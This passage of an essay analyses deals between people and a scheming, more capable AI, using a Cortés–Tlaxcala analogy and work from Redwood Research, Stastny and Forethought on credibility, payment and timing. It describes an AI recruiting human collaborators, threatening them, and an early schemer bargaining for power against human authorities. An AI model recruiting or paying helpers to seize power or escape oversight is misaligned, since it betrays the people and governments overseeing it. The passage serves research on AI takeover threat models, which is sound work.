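People dealing with a more capable AI could face a similar problem. They might be unable to tell which of its claims were true, and anyone who opened negotiations would reveal a willingness to betray the human side. The AI could then threaten them instead of paying them.

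The taxonomy of barriers treats a deal as the product of what each side gains and how credible each side's promise is. If any of these four quantities is zero, there is no deal, but a generous offer can make up for some doubt. A helper who thinks a promise has a 10% chance of being kept should want ten times as much as for a certain one, and at 1% a hundred times as much.

Promising people a larger reward soon stops making up for their doubt that they will receive it. Someone who wants a safe home gains little from the promise of a hundred homes, so helpers with modest wants are cheap to reward but hard to persuade if they doubt the promise. Redwood Research adds that an implausibly high offer can itself reduce trust.

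The value of a promise also depends on which AI made it. Copies of one system may pursue different goals in different settings, and a later version may not share an earlier one's goals. Redwood gives this as one reason an early schemer might prefer making a deal with people to relying on its successor. A person who helped an early AI could therefore see power go to a different system that had promised them nothing, just as the officials who followed Cortés had made no bargain with Tlaxcala.

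Stastny and his colleagues hope that future tools will let people read an AI's motives directly and check whether it kept a deal. The same tools might show a prospective helper whether an AI was sincere, which would give AIs an advantage over human conquerors. But the fictional company of 2028 fails to develop the tools in time, and even a sincere AI, or its successor, could later change its mind, so a helper would need evidence about what the winner will want later.

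Timing also affects which bargains are possible. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how the future will turn out. Two sides that each fear losing might agree to share the prize, but a side that knew it had won would have no reason to. This supports bargaining early, when people have the most to offer, though it leaves open who would hold the winner to the agreement.

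It is also unclear who could bargain for humanity. Tlaxcala's council could commit its warriors and ask for its own terms, but a technology company has no right to give away part of the future. One reader of the taxonomy expected governments to take an "extremely grim view" of private individuals who negotiated with misaligned systems. Individual collaborators would be bargaining secretly and probably illegally, so they would find it very hard to act together.

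The taxonomy recommends, for now, deals that both sides can complete and check quickly, with payments that are hard to take back. That advice would suit human helpers as well. Cortés could promise little except land that the Aztecs still held, but a capable AI might have money, software or medical discoveries to hand over before it had won anything. If the AI won, it could seize the money or make it worthless. A published cure would be much harder to take back, though it would not otherwise protect the people who had bargained for it.
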